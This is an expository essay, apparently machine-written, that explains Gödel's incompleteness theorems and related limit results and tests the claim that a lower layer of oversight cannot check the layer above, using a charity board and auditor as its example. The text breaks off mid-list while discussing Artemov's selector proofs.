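# Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and the Claim That a Lower Layer of Oversight Cannot Check the Layer Above It

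## What do Gödel's theorems say, and what is a layer of oversight?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of what a system of axioms can prove. Kurt Gödel published them in 1931, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. Some writers on AI and on institutions conclude from them that a lower layer of governance cannot verify or correct the layer above it.

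Suppose a charity's board writes a rulebook for its spending that sets out what counts as a proper expense, which documents count as evidence and how an audit proceeds. The board also employs an auditor, who must follow the same rulebook. One clause treats payments to firms owned by board members as ordinary purchases. The auditor goes through the year's payments, finds each of them in order, and signs. An audit could easily miss this fault, because the auditor judges the payments by the faulty clause. The claim at issue is the much stronger one that the auditor can never find such a fault, or can never establish that the rulebook is free of them, and that Gödel proved this for any subsystem working inside rules it does not revise.

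A layer is a person, body or program that makes or checks decisions within an ordered arrangement of oversight. The board is the upper layer because its rules and decisions bind the auditor, the lower layer. A fixed frame is the set of axioms, concepts, goals and evidence that a reasoner uses without revising. This auditor's frame includes the rulebook's definition of an ordinary purchase. Gödel's theorems are about formal theories, and how much of them applies to the charity depends on exactly what they state.

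### Formal theories

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. The theory proves a sentence when some finite chain of permitted steps leads from the axioms to that sentence. It refutes a sentence when it proves its negation.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, meaning both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences.

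One theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other does, and more. The weakest theory that matters here is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, whose seven axioms govern zero, the step from a number to the next one, addition and multiplication. Q proves 2 + 2 = 4 and every other correct sum. For each particular number n, it proves that 0 + n = n, but it does not prove the general law that 0 + x = x for every x. Peano arithmetic, or PA, proves this law by adding the principle of induction (if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it). ZFC, the usual axiom system for sets, is far stronger than PA once statements about numbers are translated into statements about sets. It is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

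### "Some number passes" and "every number passes"

Two kinds of arithmetical sentence, Σ1 and Π1, behave very differently under proof. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes this mechanical check". A mechanical check is a computation that always ends with a yes or a no. "This program eventually stops" is a Σ1 sentence because it means that, for some number n, the program has stopped after n steps. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, because denying that every number passes means asserting that some number fails.

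Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. Peter Smith proves this in a textbook, and *Robinson Arithmetic is Σ1-complete* (2013), a reader's notes on the book, sets out the result. Suppose such a sentence is true because some number, say 17, passes the check. Running the check on 17 is a finite computation, and the axioms of Q are enough to prove each step. So Q proves that 17 passes, and therefore that some number passes.

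Q does not prove every true Π1 sentence. Checking finitely many cases does not prove a claim about all numbers, and Q cannot prove, for example, that 0 + x = x for all x. Q does refute every false Π1 sentence, because such a sentence has a counterexample, and the statement that the counterexample exists is a true Σ1 sentence, which Q proves.

### The first theorem

In its modern form, the first incompleteness theorem is that if a consistent formal theory T contains Q and a program can list T's axioms, then the language of T has a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.

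Gödel had assumed a little more than consistency. Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, showed that consistency is enough, and logicians often call the result the Gödel–Rosser theorem. It also applies to theories that are not about numbers, such as set theory. Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, states the result for every theory with computably listed axioms in which one can interpret Q, meaning that one can define stand-ins for the numbers and translate Q's theorems into theorems about them.

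Each of the conditions is needed. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it leaves none undecided. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic, taken as axioms, is consistent and proves or disproves every arithmetical sentence, but no program can list it. Some theories with too little arithmetic prove or disprove every sentence they can express.

The proof builds an unprovable sentence, in a handful of steps.

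1. Turn formulas into numbers. Gödel gave each symbol a number (1 for zero, 3 for the sign "the successor of") and used these as exponents on successive primes. The expression "the successor of zero" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. A proof is a finite series of formulas, so it receives a code number as well.
2. Turn proof-checking into arithmetic. A computer can check proofs, so "x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y" is a mechanical check on two numbers, and T settles every particular case of it correctly. Write Prov(y) for "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code y". This has the Σ1 form.
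3. Make a sentence about its own code. List all formulas that have one blank for a number. Consider the formula "filling the blank of formula number n with n itself gives a sentence that T does not prove". It has one blank, namely n, so it stands somewhere in the list, say at place q. Fill its blank with q. The resulting sentence, G, is true exactly when T does not prove the sentence one gets by filling formula q with q, and that sentence is G. Inside T this becomes a provable equivalence: G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G.
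4. Suppose that T proves G. The proof has a code, T verifies that code, and so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence T then also proves the negation of G, and T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.
5. Suppose that T refutes G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G, although by the previous step no number does. T has proved a false Σ1 sentence. Gödel excluded this with his additional assumption, which he called ω-consistency.

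Popular accounts often describe G as saying of itself that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this description, since step 3 shows only that two sentences provably have the same truth value. G is a claim about one definite formula, which then turns out to be G, so the construction is not circular.

Rosser's improvement replaces G with a sentence R, which is true exactly when, for every proof of R, some proof of its negation has a smaller code number. If a consistent T proved R by a proof with code n, a finite search below n would find no proof of the negation. T could reproduce that search, so T would refute R. If T instead refuted R by a proof with code m, a finite search up to m would find no proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a code larger than m, with a refutation already below it, which is what R requires, so T would prove R. Either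 way T would be inconsistent, so consistency is the only assumption needed.

G is true whenever T is consistent, because it amounts to the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of G", and step 4 shows that no number does. When G is called "true but unprovable", this means unprovable in T. Anyone may add G to T as a new axiom, and the enlarged theory proves G in one line. The enlarged theory has a new Gödel sentence, and so does every further extension whose axioms a program can list. Gödel pointed out that adding the negation of G to T instead gives a consistent theory, provided T is consistent. That theory proves that there is a proof of G in T when there is none, so it is the example promised above of a consistent theory that proves something false.

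### The second theorem

Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1". It expresses that T is consistent, and it has the Π1 form because it is true exactly when every number passes the check of not coding such a proof. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory T with computably listed axioms and enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T). The standard proofs need slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem does, something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which is between Q and PA in strength.

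The second theorem follows quickly from the first. Step 4 relies only on T's consistency, and its reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in T. So T proves "if Con(T), then G", and Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, describes formalizing this conditional inside T as essentially the whole proof. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. A consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either. John von Neumann, who heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930, independently worked out that the unprovability of consistency follows and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November.

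The theorem holds only if Con(T) expresses consistency in the straightforward way. If the sentence uses Rosser's altered notion of proof instead of the ordinary one, T does prove it. The theorem also rules out only a proof within T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians can show that many theories are consistent by a conclusive argument of another sort. A proof of Con(T) within T wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted T's consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency.

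Proving that T is consistent thus takes stronger assumptions than proving that it is inconsistent. If T is consistent, T itself does not prove Con(T). If T is inconsistent, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The statement that such a number exists is then a true Σ1 sentence, so even Q proves it.

### Truth, halting and the behaviour of programs

Alfred Tarski's theorem is about truth rather than proof. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Then its language contains no formula Tr(x) such that, for every sentence A, T proves that Tr(⌜A⌝) holds exactly when A does. With such a formula, the construction in step 3 would produce a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own untruth, as in the liar paradox, and T would be inconsistent. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one. For example, second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well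 as for numbers, defines truth for the sentences of PA. Because T's language cannot define truth for its own sentences, it has no single sentence that expresses T's soundness, although it has one that expresses T's consistency.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. The result that no program answers correctly in every case comes from Alan Turing's 1936–37 work on abstract computing machines. If some program H did, we could use it to build a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops, so H cannot exist. Running a program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, so the difficulty is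 only in establishing that a program never stops.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm decides correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is returning 0 for every input. Given a program p and an input i, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on i, discards the result and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 for every input exactly when p stops on i, so an algorithm that decided the property would decide the halting problem. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about its first thousand steps, which another program can answer by reading the text or running those steps.

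### Undecidability and incompleteness

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, and arguments about oversight easily confuse them. In the title of Gödel's paper, it describes a single sentence that a given theory neither proves nor refutes. This is incompleteness, which is relative to the theory, and adding an axiom can settle any one such sentence. An undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case, whatever axioms we choose. A single question can't be undecidable in this second sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

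If a theory with computably listed axioms is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, then an algorithm can decide whether it proves a given sentence by generating proofs until the sentence or its negation appears. A sound formal theory that settled every sentence of the form "program p stops on input i" would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So every sound formal theory able to express these sentences leaves some of them open. This is another way to prove incompleteness. An incomplete theory can still be decidable, however. The axioms for a dense ordering, in which there is a third point between any two, leave open whether there is a first point, yet an algorithm can decide which sentences follow from them.

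### Theories that escape

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine which. A rulebook whose only arithmetic is adding up claims and comparing the totals with fixed limits needs no more than this, so Gödel's theorems would not apply to its rules if they were written out formally.

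The theory of real closed fields is a more surprising case, because it has both addition and multiplication. It is the elementary theory of the real numbers, and Tarski proved it complete and decidable, together with elementary Euclidean geometry. Gödel's argument does not apply because the theory's language cannot define the set of whole numbers, which the argument needs to code formulas. For example, x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no integer solutions. An algorithm can decide whether any polynomial equation like this one has a real solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can do the same for integer solutions.

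### Certifying, detecting and correcting

The word "check" covers several jobs the charity might want its auditor to do. Certifying means establishing that a system has no error of a given kind, for instance that no payment this year went to a board member's firm. Detecting means finding a particular error, such as a specific invoice from that firm. Correcting means changing or overruling a faulty decision or rule, with or without proof that it is faulty.

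When there are infinitely many possible cases and a mechanical test recognises an error, certifying that there are no errors means establishing a Π1 sentence, and detecting an error means establishing a Σ1 sentence. The second theorem limits certification but puts no similar limit on detection, because if a formal theory is inconsistent, Q proves that it is, however strong the theory. When the number of cases is finite, this logical difference no longer matters, because a mechanical check can cover every case. An auditor with 40,000 payments, for example, can establish that "every payment passes" by examining them all. Claims about everything the rules could ever permit, or every input a program could ever receive, cover infinitely many cases.

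Nothing in the theorems corresponds to correction, since formal theories do not amend one another. The charity's members can vote out the clause about purchases because they dislike it, without proving anything. An auditor who can prove that the clause is faulty may have no power to change it.

"Above" refers to authority when it describes layers of oversight, and to strength when it describes theories. The board's decisions bind the auditor, whichever of them reasons better, whereas a stronger theory proves everything a weaker one does and more. The layer with less authority can therefore be the stronger reasoner, as when a board of volunteers employs a forensic accountant who can follow every argument they can and many that they cannot. Some pairs of theories cannot be ranked by strength at all. If G is added to a sound theory T, and its negation is added to T separately, the two resulting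 theories are both consistent, but each proves a sentence that the other refutes, so neither is stronger. People's knowledge often cannot be ranked either. The accountant knows ledgers, a board member who once ran a hospice knows what care costs, and neither knows everything that the other does.

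## How does the argument run, and who makes it?

Gödel's theorems are about what formal theories can prove, so applying them to a charity's board and its auditor requires further premises. The strongest form of the argument has six such premises.

1. Each layer reasons as a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic. Its rules and background beliefs are the axioms, and it accepts only what follows from them.
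2. The upper layer's theory contains the lower layer's, so the board can prove whatever the auditor can prove.
3. To verify a layer is to prove that its theory is consistent or sound.
4. A layer that cannot certify a theory cannot detect or correct errors in it either.
5. The frame is fixed, and no evidence enters from outside.
6. Rank in authority matches rank in strength, so the layer that gives the orders also has the stronger theory.

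The conclusion is that the auditor can neither verify the board nor correct it.

Each of these premises is somewhat plausible. A program that applies written rules comes close to fitting premise 1. The board can read the auditor's reasoning and add its own, which supports premise 2. The motivation for premise 3 is that a certificate is worth more if it covers every case, as a proof does. Premise 4 rests on the idea that nobody can recognise a mistake without an assured standard of what is right. Premise 5 fits an auditor who may not amend the rulebook or ask for documents outside it. Premise 6 has some support because organisations try to promote the people who understand most. Someone who knows only the organisation chart needs premise 6 to believe premise 2.

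### Three claims and the premises behind them

It is easy to slide between three claims on the way to the conclusion, although they need different premises.

| Claim | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| A layer cannot certify itself | 1 and 3 |
| A lower layer cannot certify an upper one | 1, 2 and 3, with 6 if we know only who commands whom |
| Errors in a shared frame are invisible to all who share it | 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
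| A lower layer can neither verify nor correct an upper one | All six |

Premises 1 and 3 treat layers as theories and verification as proof. Under those premises, the claim that a layer cannot certify itself is the second incompleteness theorem. The theory cannot prove its own soundness either, because it cannot even express it. The limit does not depend on authority and would apply equally to a bookkeeper with nobody above or below them.

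The claim about an upper layer adds premise 2. If the auditor's theory proved the board's theory consistent, then the board's theory, which contains the auditor's, would prove this too, and the second theorem rules that out. The argument fails without containment. For example, an auditor who reasons in ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, but a board that reasons in PA cannot prove that ZFC is. The limit depends on the relative strength of the two theories, and only premise 6 connects it to authority.

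The claim about shared frames is about detection, so it depends on premise 4. But some errors in a frame are visible from inside it. Suppose one clause of the charity's rulebook requires two signatures on every payment above £5,000, and another requires only the director's signature on urgent repairs. The clauses conflict over an urgent repair bill of £6,000, and anyone who applies both to it will notice.

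Other errors stay hidden, but often for reasons unrelated to Gödel. The auditor who approves payments to board members' firms may have no category for conflicts of interest and no record of who owns which firm, so nothing looks wrong. This would be true even if the rulebook's only arithmetic were addition, in which case the incompleteness theorems would not apply. An extract from the company register would supply the missing ownership information, but no number of documents will make a consistent theory prove its own consistency. Premise 5 therefore supports a modest version of the claim without any mathematical logic, namely that errors which leave no trace within a frame stay hidden there until outside information arrives.

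### Beer's metasystems

Some writers start from the limit theorems. Debray applied Gödel to whole societies, while Gumbau Mezquita's supervisory tower and Spivack's no-final-judge theorem belong to the debate about undecidability. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, instead arrived at a hierarchy of layers through his work on running steelworks and other large organisations. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations.

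In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer imagines a computer that searches by trial and error for better ways to run a business. It may find a strategy that its makers cannot understand. It can learn which changes raise profit, but somebody has to specify that higher profit is better. If the makers can no longer specify what "better" means, Beer argues, another control system must judge the first system's results by a criterion of its own. For example, a system that weighs market demand would judge one that plans production, and a third that weighs short-term against long-term profit would judge the second. He takes survival to be the ultimate criterion.

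Beer calls the judging system a metasystem, and the language it uses to discuss the lower system's statements a metalanguage. He illustrates both with a small machine in which a roulette wheel activates one of ten contacts. Five contacts rest on a strip that lights a red bulb and five on a strip that lights a green one, so each colour comes up half the time. The machine's own language can express these odds but not that red is better than green.

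A man who likes red now trains the machine. He presses a "reward" switch when the red bulb lights, which shifts the strips by one notch and raises the chance of red to 60 per cent. When green comes up he presses "punish", and the chance of red rises to 70 per cent. The man's employer receives ten pounds for every green light and pays ten for every red. The trainer understands colours but not money, so the employer threatens to take away his job and lodging unless green comes up more often than red. Two philosophers above the employer arranged the payments to find out whether greed would make a man do something pointless. At each level the controller uses rewards and penalties to steer a person or machine that does not share the controller's language. Beer calls this an algedonic loop, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

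The machine lacks the vocabulary to state "Red is better than green", which is a different problem from incompleteness. Gödel's sentence G and the consistency sentence Con(T) can both be stated in T's own language, but T fails to prove them. Beer conflates the two problems. He writes that virtually any logical language contains propositions "whose truth or falsity cannot be settled within the framework of that language", but his example is a machine that cannot express the proposition. Tarski's richer and poorer languages are a closer parallel.

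The word "virtually" matters too, because Presburger arithmetic can prove or disprove every sentence it can express. Beer gives the logical paradoxes as his example and refers readers to his earlier *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) for the reasons. He does not mention Gödel in this passage. A later cybernetician, Yolles (2004), made the connection to Gödel explicit in *Implications for Beer's ontological system/metasystem dichotomy*, which proposes a way to explore Beer's achievements "externally", following Gödel.

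Every metalanguage needs a further one to discuss it, so the series has no logical end. Beer accepts this but says that in practice people stop at some level and treat it as final, which he calls illogical but unavoidable. For the head of a corporation, the next levels up are the industry and then the government. Beer adds that nobody can influence more than one or two metasystems above their own. He offers no evidence for that number, but his remark allows for some upward influence.

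Two details of Beer's account count against the six-premise argument. In his glossary he notes that a metasystem is of a higher logical order but need not be senior in command. His example is a school timetable, which is metasystemic to the timetable of a single class. The clerk who draws up the school timetable may command nobody, so premise 6 does not follow from Beer's idea of levels. His wood-and-brass machine counts against premise 4, because the trainer changes its behaviour without knowing how it works, let alone proving anything about it. Beer's controllers all act downwards, but the method does not depend on rank, since a strike puts the same kind of pressure on a board.

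Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, describes the mature version of the theory. A viable system is one capable of independent existence, such as an animal, a firm or a state, and it has five subsystems. System One consists of the parts that produce the whole. System Three handles present operations, System Four handles foresight and System Five handles identity, and these three form the metasystem. Each viable system contains others and is itself contained in a larger one. In a state, the citizens are ultimately System One. Beer worked for President Salvador Allende's government in Chile from 1971 to 1973, and he thought of Allende as System Five until Allende told him that System Five was the people. If Allende was right, the same people are at both the bottom and the top of the structure, so a single hierarchy of authority cannot describe them.

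The limit on control that matters most to Beer is the law of requisite variety, which he took from the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. This is also not a limit on proof. Suppose that a system faces twelve kinds of disturbance and that, under any one response, each kind leads to a different outcome. A regulator with three responses can then reduce the twelve possible outcomes to four at best, and one with two responses can reduce them to six. Managers usually have far fewer responses than their workforce has ways of behaving, so the law mainly restricts the upper layer's control over the lower one.

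Beer says that nobody can prove a model, including his own, and that the test is whether it survives attempts to falsify it. Much of his confidence comes from how quickly users of the model find half a dozen causes of concern in an organisation, often within a day. This is weak support, because most organisations have that many problems, and an analyst with a checklist of five functions will probably find some of them whether or not the theory is true.

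### Williams's Recursive Coherence Principle

*The Recursive Coherence Principle* (2025), a more recent preprint by Andy E. Williams of the Caribbean Center for Collective Intelligence, does present a theorem. Williams argues that when reasoning systems of order N−1 make up a larger system of order N, the larger system can stay coherent only if an operator of order N spans and aligns its parts. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

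The theorem depends on four definitions:

- A conceptual space, C, is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are reversible steps of reasoning.
- A transformation of the space is coherent if it preserves the relations that give the concepts their meaning. This is a matter of consistency rather than truth, so a coherent system can be wrong.
- The coherence test, χ, takes any structure-preserving transformation of the shared space and returns 1 if it is coherent and 0 if it is not. Williams assumes that χ is decidable.
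- A Functional Model of Intelligence, or FMI, consists of χ together with six operations, which evaluate, model, stabilise, adapt, decompose and bridge between concepts.

Williams first argues that a coherent system must have such an operator, in four steps.

1. The subsystems reason in separate spaces, so nobody can chain a step from one to a step from another. Chaining them requires a shared space.
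2. A one-to-one map γ carries each subsystem's space into the shared space, keeping distinct concepts distinct and preserving their relations. A step T in the subsystem becomes γ ∘ T ∘ γ⁻¹ in the shared space: go back to the subsystem, take the step, and return.
3. Steps that are coherent one by one may not be coherent in combination. The system therefore needs χ, which must work on chains of any length and must come from the system's own mechanisms, without outside supervision. The only known architecture that can do this, Williams says, is an FMI.
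4. The system must also diagnose and repair incoherence. The six operations are the minimum for this, and every coherent transformation is some combination of them, so the system must contain an FMI.

Williams then argues in the other direction. If the system has a shared space, the maps and an FMI, each subsystem's steps remain coherent after the move to the shared space. The system can test any chain of these steps with χ and repair it with the six operations. It can therefore reason coherently at any depth, which he calls recursive coherence.

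The mathematical-looking part of the proof establishes very little. We can meet the conditions in step 2 by putting the subsystems' spaces side by side, with no links between them, and letting each step act only on its own space. The steps then combine without difficulty, but nothing aligns or oversees the subsystems. Everything distinctive comes from steps 3 and 4, where Williams relies on his own unpublished manuscripts. Even if the FMI is the only known architecture of its kind, others may be possible, and he lists the search for alternatives as future work. In the other direction, he assumes a system that can test and repair all its reasoning, and concludes that it can keep its reasoning coherent.

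Williams also offers two practical cases. In one, institutions repeatedly rejected a development proposal with a projected impact per dollar 750 times that of the alternatives. In the other, more information made political polarisation worse, according to a simulation and diagnostic model. He attributes both failures to missing FMI functions and reports a partial recovery in the first case once people applied the model. But the 750 figure is a projection, and he does not compare the cases with similar groups that did without an FMI, so they do not show that an FMI is necessary.

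The paper mentions Gödel once, after the proof, and does not list him in its references. Williams calls the breakdown of coherence a "semantic analogue" of incompleteness, arguing that no fixed structure can guarantee alignment in a system whose concepts change as it meets new things. Gödel's incompleteness is a different kind of problem because it does not depend on a formal theory encountering anything new.

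The proof assumes that the system has an internal test that is always right about coherence, which is opposite in spirit to the claim that a layer cannot certify itself. Whether such a test can exist depends on what coherence covers. In a finite network of concepts, a program can check whether a transformation preserves every link by checking each one. If coherence instead depended on which outputs the subsystems' programs give for which inputs, Rice's theorem would rule out a test that is always right. Williams is therefore either describing systems simple enough that the limit theorems do not apply or assuming something that those theorems forbid.

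The argument about oversight also concerns whether a lower layer can check a higher one, while Williams describes what higher layers do for lower ones. He says that each layer maintains the integrity of the layer below it, and that no amount of outside oversight can replace a system's own internal coherence. A lower layer may need help from above, but this does not imply that it cannot check what is above it. "Order" is also not a rank of authority, since a system of order N is one made up of systems of order N−1. The auditor is not part of the board, but both are parts of the charity, so the theorem would put them at the same level.

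Williams comes closer to the claim about shared frames in his comments on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety. He argues that a closed set of axioms cannot capture human values, because people are still forming them, and that reliable reasoning has to look beyond any single framework. He again argues from novelty rather than incompleteness. These comments have not been peer reviewed either. Forum readers scored his posts between −5 and 1, though the scores don't show whether he is right.

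## Can a weaker theory prove a stronger one free of error?

One part of the argument about upper and lower layers is a theorem with a short proof. Let T and S be consistent formal theories with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem to apply, with S the stronger. Suppose also that S includes T's axioms, or at least that T can verify a translation of its own proofs into proofs in S.

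1. A proof of 0 = 1 in T would yield a proof of 0 = 1 in S.
2. T has enough arithmetic to reason this way about the codes of proofs. It therefore proves "if Con(S), then Con(T)".
3. If T also proved Con(S), it would prove Con(T).
4. By the second theorem, T does not prove Con(T), so it does not prove Con(S) either.

A stronger theory can still prove a weaker one consistent. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). Inside ZFC, we can form the set of all natural numbers and define what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of them. We can then show that PA's axioms are true, that its rules lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true. We cannot give this argument inside PA because, by Tarski's theorem, PA's language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. A simpler way to get a theory that proves Con(T) is to add Con(T) to T as an axiom, a step that Turing and Feferman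 repeated through infinitely many levels.

However, a stronger theory does not always prove the weaker one consistent. Adding the negation of Con(T) to T, like adding the negation of G, gives a stronger theory that is consistent but proves something false, in this case that T is inconsistent.

### What is a consistency proof worth?

If T meets the conditions of the second theorem, it can prove Con(T) only if it is inconsistent. Finding such a proof would therefore give a doubter no reassurance and would show that T is inconsistent. So we lose little when a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

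A consistency proof in a stronger theory S is not much better for somebody who doubts T. If T is inconsistent, then S is too, and S still proves Con(T) because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The proof of Con(PA) in ZFC is good mathematics, but a person who worries about PA has more reason to worry about ZFC.

A proof of Con(S) in T would be valuable if T were weak and uncontroversial and S were strong and doubtful, because our confidence in T would then extend to S. Con(S) is a Π1 sentence, and T refutes every false Π1 sentence, so if T is consistent and proves Con(S), then S is consistent. David Hilbert hoped for something like this in the 1920s, when he tried to justify the mathematics of infinite sets by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. The derivation above rules out a direct proof of this kind, but several results recover part of what he wanted.

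### Gentzen's proof

Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 by reasoning that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. His proof needs an ordering that goes past the ordinary numbers. The ordering begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, continues after all of these with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later reaches ω·2, ω², ω^ω and taller and taller towers of powers. The first position after all these finite towers is called ε₀.

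Any sequence that keeps moving down this ordering must end. From ω + 5 it can move down five steps to ω, but the next move must land on a finite number, perhaps a billion, and then only finitely many moves remain. Gentzen assigned every proof in PA a position below ε₀. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower position. If one such proof existed, repeating this step would produce a sequence that moves down the ordering forever. That is impossible, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

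We can carry out Gentzen's argument in primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, together with induction up to ε₀ for mechanically checkable properties. The resulting theory proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, but PA proves instances of induction for complicated properties that Gentzen's theory does not. Neither theory contains the other, so the derivation about weaker and stronger theories does not apply. As Gadsby (2025) recounts in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gentzen also showed that PA proves the induction principle up to each particular position below ε₀. PA does not prove the principle for ε₀ itself.

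Gentzen's proof can reassure someone who finds the ordering clearer than unrestricted induction that PA is consistent, but it did not settle the matter for everyone. In 2011, the mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he had proved PA inconsistent. He withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, but he still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

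For oversight, this means that one reasoner may be able to certify another without being stronger. A charity's auditor is in a position a little like Gentzen's if the auditor relies on one principle that the board never uses and does without several that the board relies on.

### Consistent if the old theory is

A weak theory can also prove that a stronger one is consistent if some base theory is consistent. In 1938 Gödel showed that if ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. His proof gives a mechanical way to convert any contradiction in the larger theory into one in ZF. Primitive recursive arithmetic, which is far weaker than either theory, is enough to verify the conversion.

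Suppose the charity's board adds a chapter to the rulebook that lets staff record expenses in dollars at a fixed exchange rate. The auditor can convert every dollar entry back to pounds and show that any conflict involving the new chapter already existed in the old rules. This proves that the chapter adds no new conflicts, but not that the old rules were free of them.

Relative consistency proofs work for many additions to a theory, but not for all. Let T⁺ be T with Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, added as an axiom. Suppose T proved "if T is consistent, so is T⁺". T⁺ would prove this too, and since Con(T) is one of its axioms, it would also prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T⁺ would then be inconsistent, so T cannot give such a proof for a consistent T⁺.

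A relative consistency proof can also exist for a theory that proves something false. T proves that if T is consistent, then so is T with the negation of Con(T) added, yet that enlarged theory falsely proves T inconsistent. The relative consistency proof rules out only new contradictions, and a theory without contradictions can still be wrong, just as a consistent rulebook can contain a bad rule.

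### Every finite part

PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for each property that its language can express. Any proof uses only finitely many of them. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms.

The method avoids Tarski's theorem because PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, measured by how many times "every" and "some" alternate. To certify a finite part of PA, we choose a level high enough to cover its axioms and rearrange its proofs so that they use only sentences within that level. PA then proves that the axioms are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

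PA cannot combine these certificates into a proof of Con(PA), even though a contradiction in PA would have to appear in some finite part. Each finite part needs its own proof, and larger parts need proofs that use more of PA's induction axioms. A single proof in PA has only finitely many steps, so it cannot use all of these axioms. The same reasoning shows that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA. If one were, PA would be one of its own finite parts and would prove its own consistency. ZFC likewise proves the consistency of any finite set of its axioms.

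### Theories that do prove their own consistency

The second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and Dan Willard has built consistent theories that have slightly less and prove their own consistency. They can express that x times y equals z, and prove it for particular numbers, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that, the usual proof of the second theorem does not go through, because it combines codes of proofs into much larger codes that the theory must prove exist.

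Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. You can write such an axiom for Peano arithmetic too, but adding it makes the theory inconsistent. The difficult part is proving, from outside Willard's theories, that they remain consistent with the axiom included.

A small change in assumptions can determine whether a theory can prove its own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) recounts Willard's finding that two of his constructions fail if we add the assumption that products always exist. The outcome can even depend on the style of proof. For one weak theory, no consistent extension proves itself free of contradictions obtainable by semantic tableaux, a method that splits a sentence into cases. But an extension can prove itself free of contradictions if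 we consider only Herbrand-style proofs, some of which are exponentially longer. Such a theory assumes its own consistency as an axiom, so its proof gives a sceptic no new reason for confidence. Willard's theories do refute the slogan that no consistent system can prove its own consistency.

### Artemov's challenge

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, goes further, claiming that PA can prove its own consistency and that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from the second theorem for nearly a century. He does not dispute the theorem, but argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express consistency.

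Artemov treats consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. To prove a series, he says, we need a selector, a program that takes a number n and produces a proof of the nth statement, and a verifier, a single proof that the selector always works. He points out that mathematicians already accept such proofs. For example, we show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a recipe that, for any pair, works out the coefficients and proves the identity.

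His selector for PA builds on Mostowski's method. Given a derivation D, it proceeds as follows.

1. Measure the complexity of the sentences in D, and choose a definition of truth that covers them all.
2. Prove that every line of D is true by this definition.
3. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true by it, and conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

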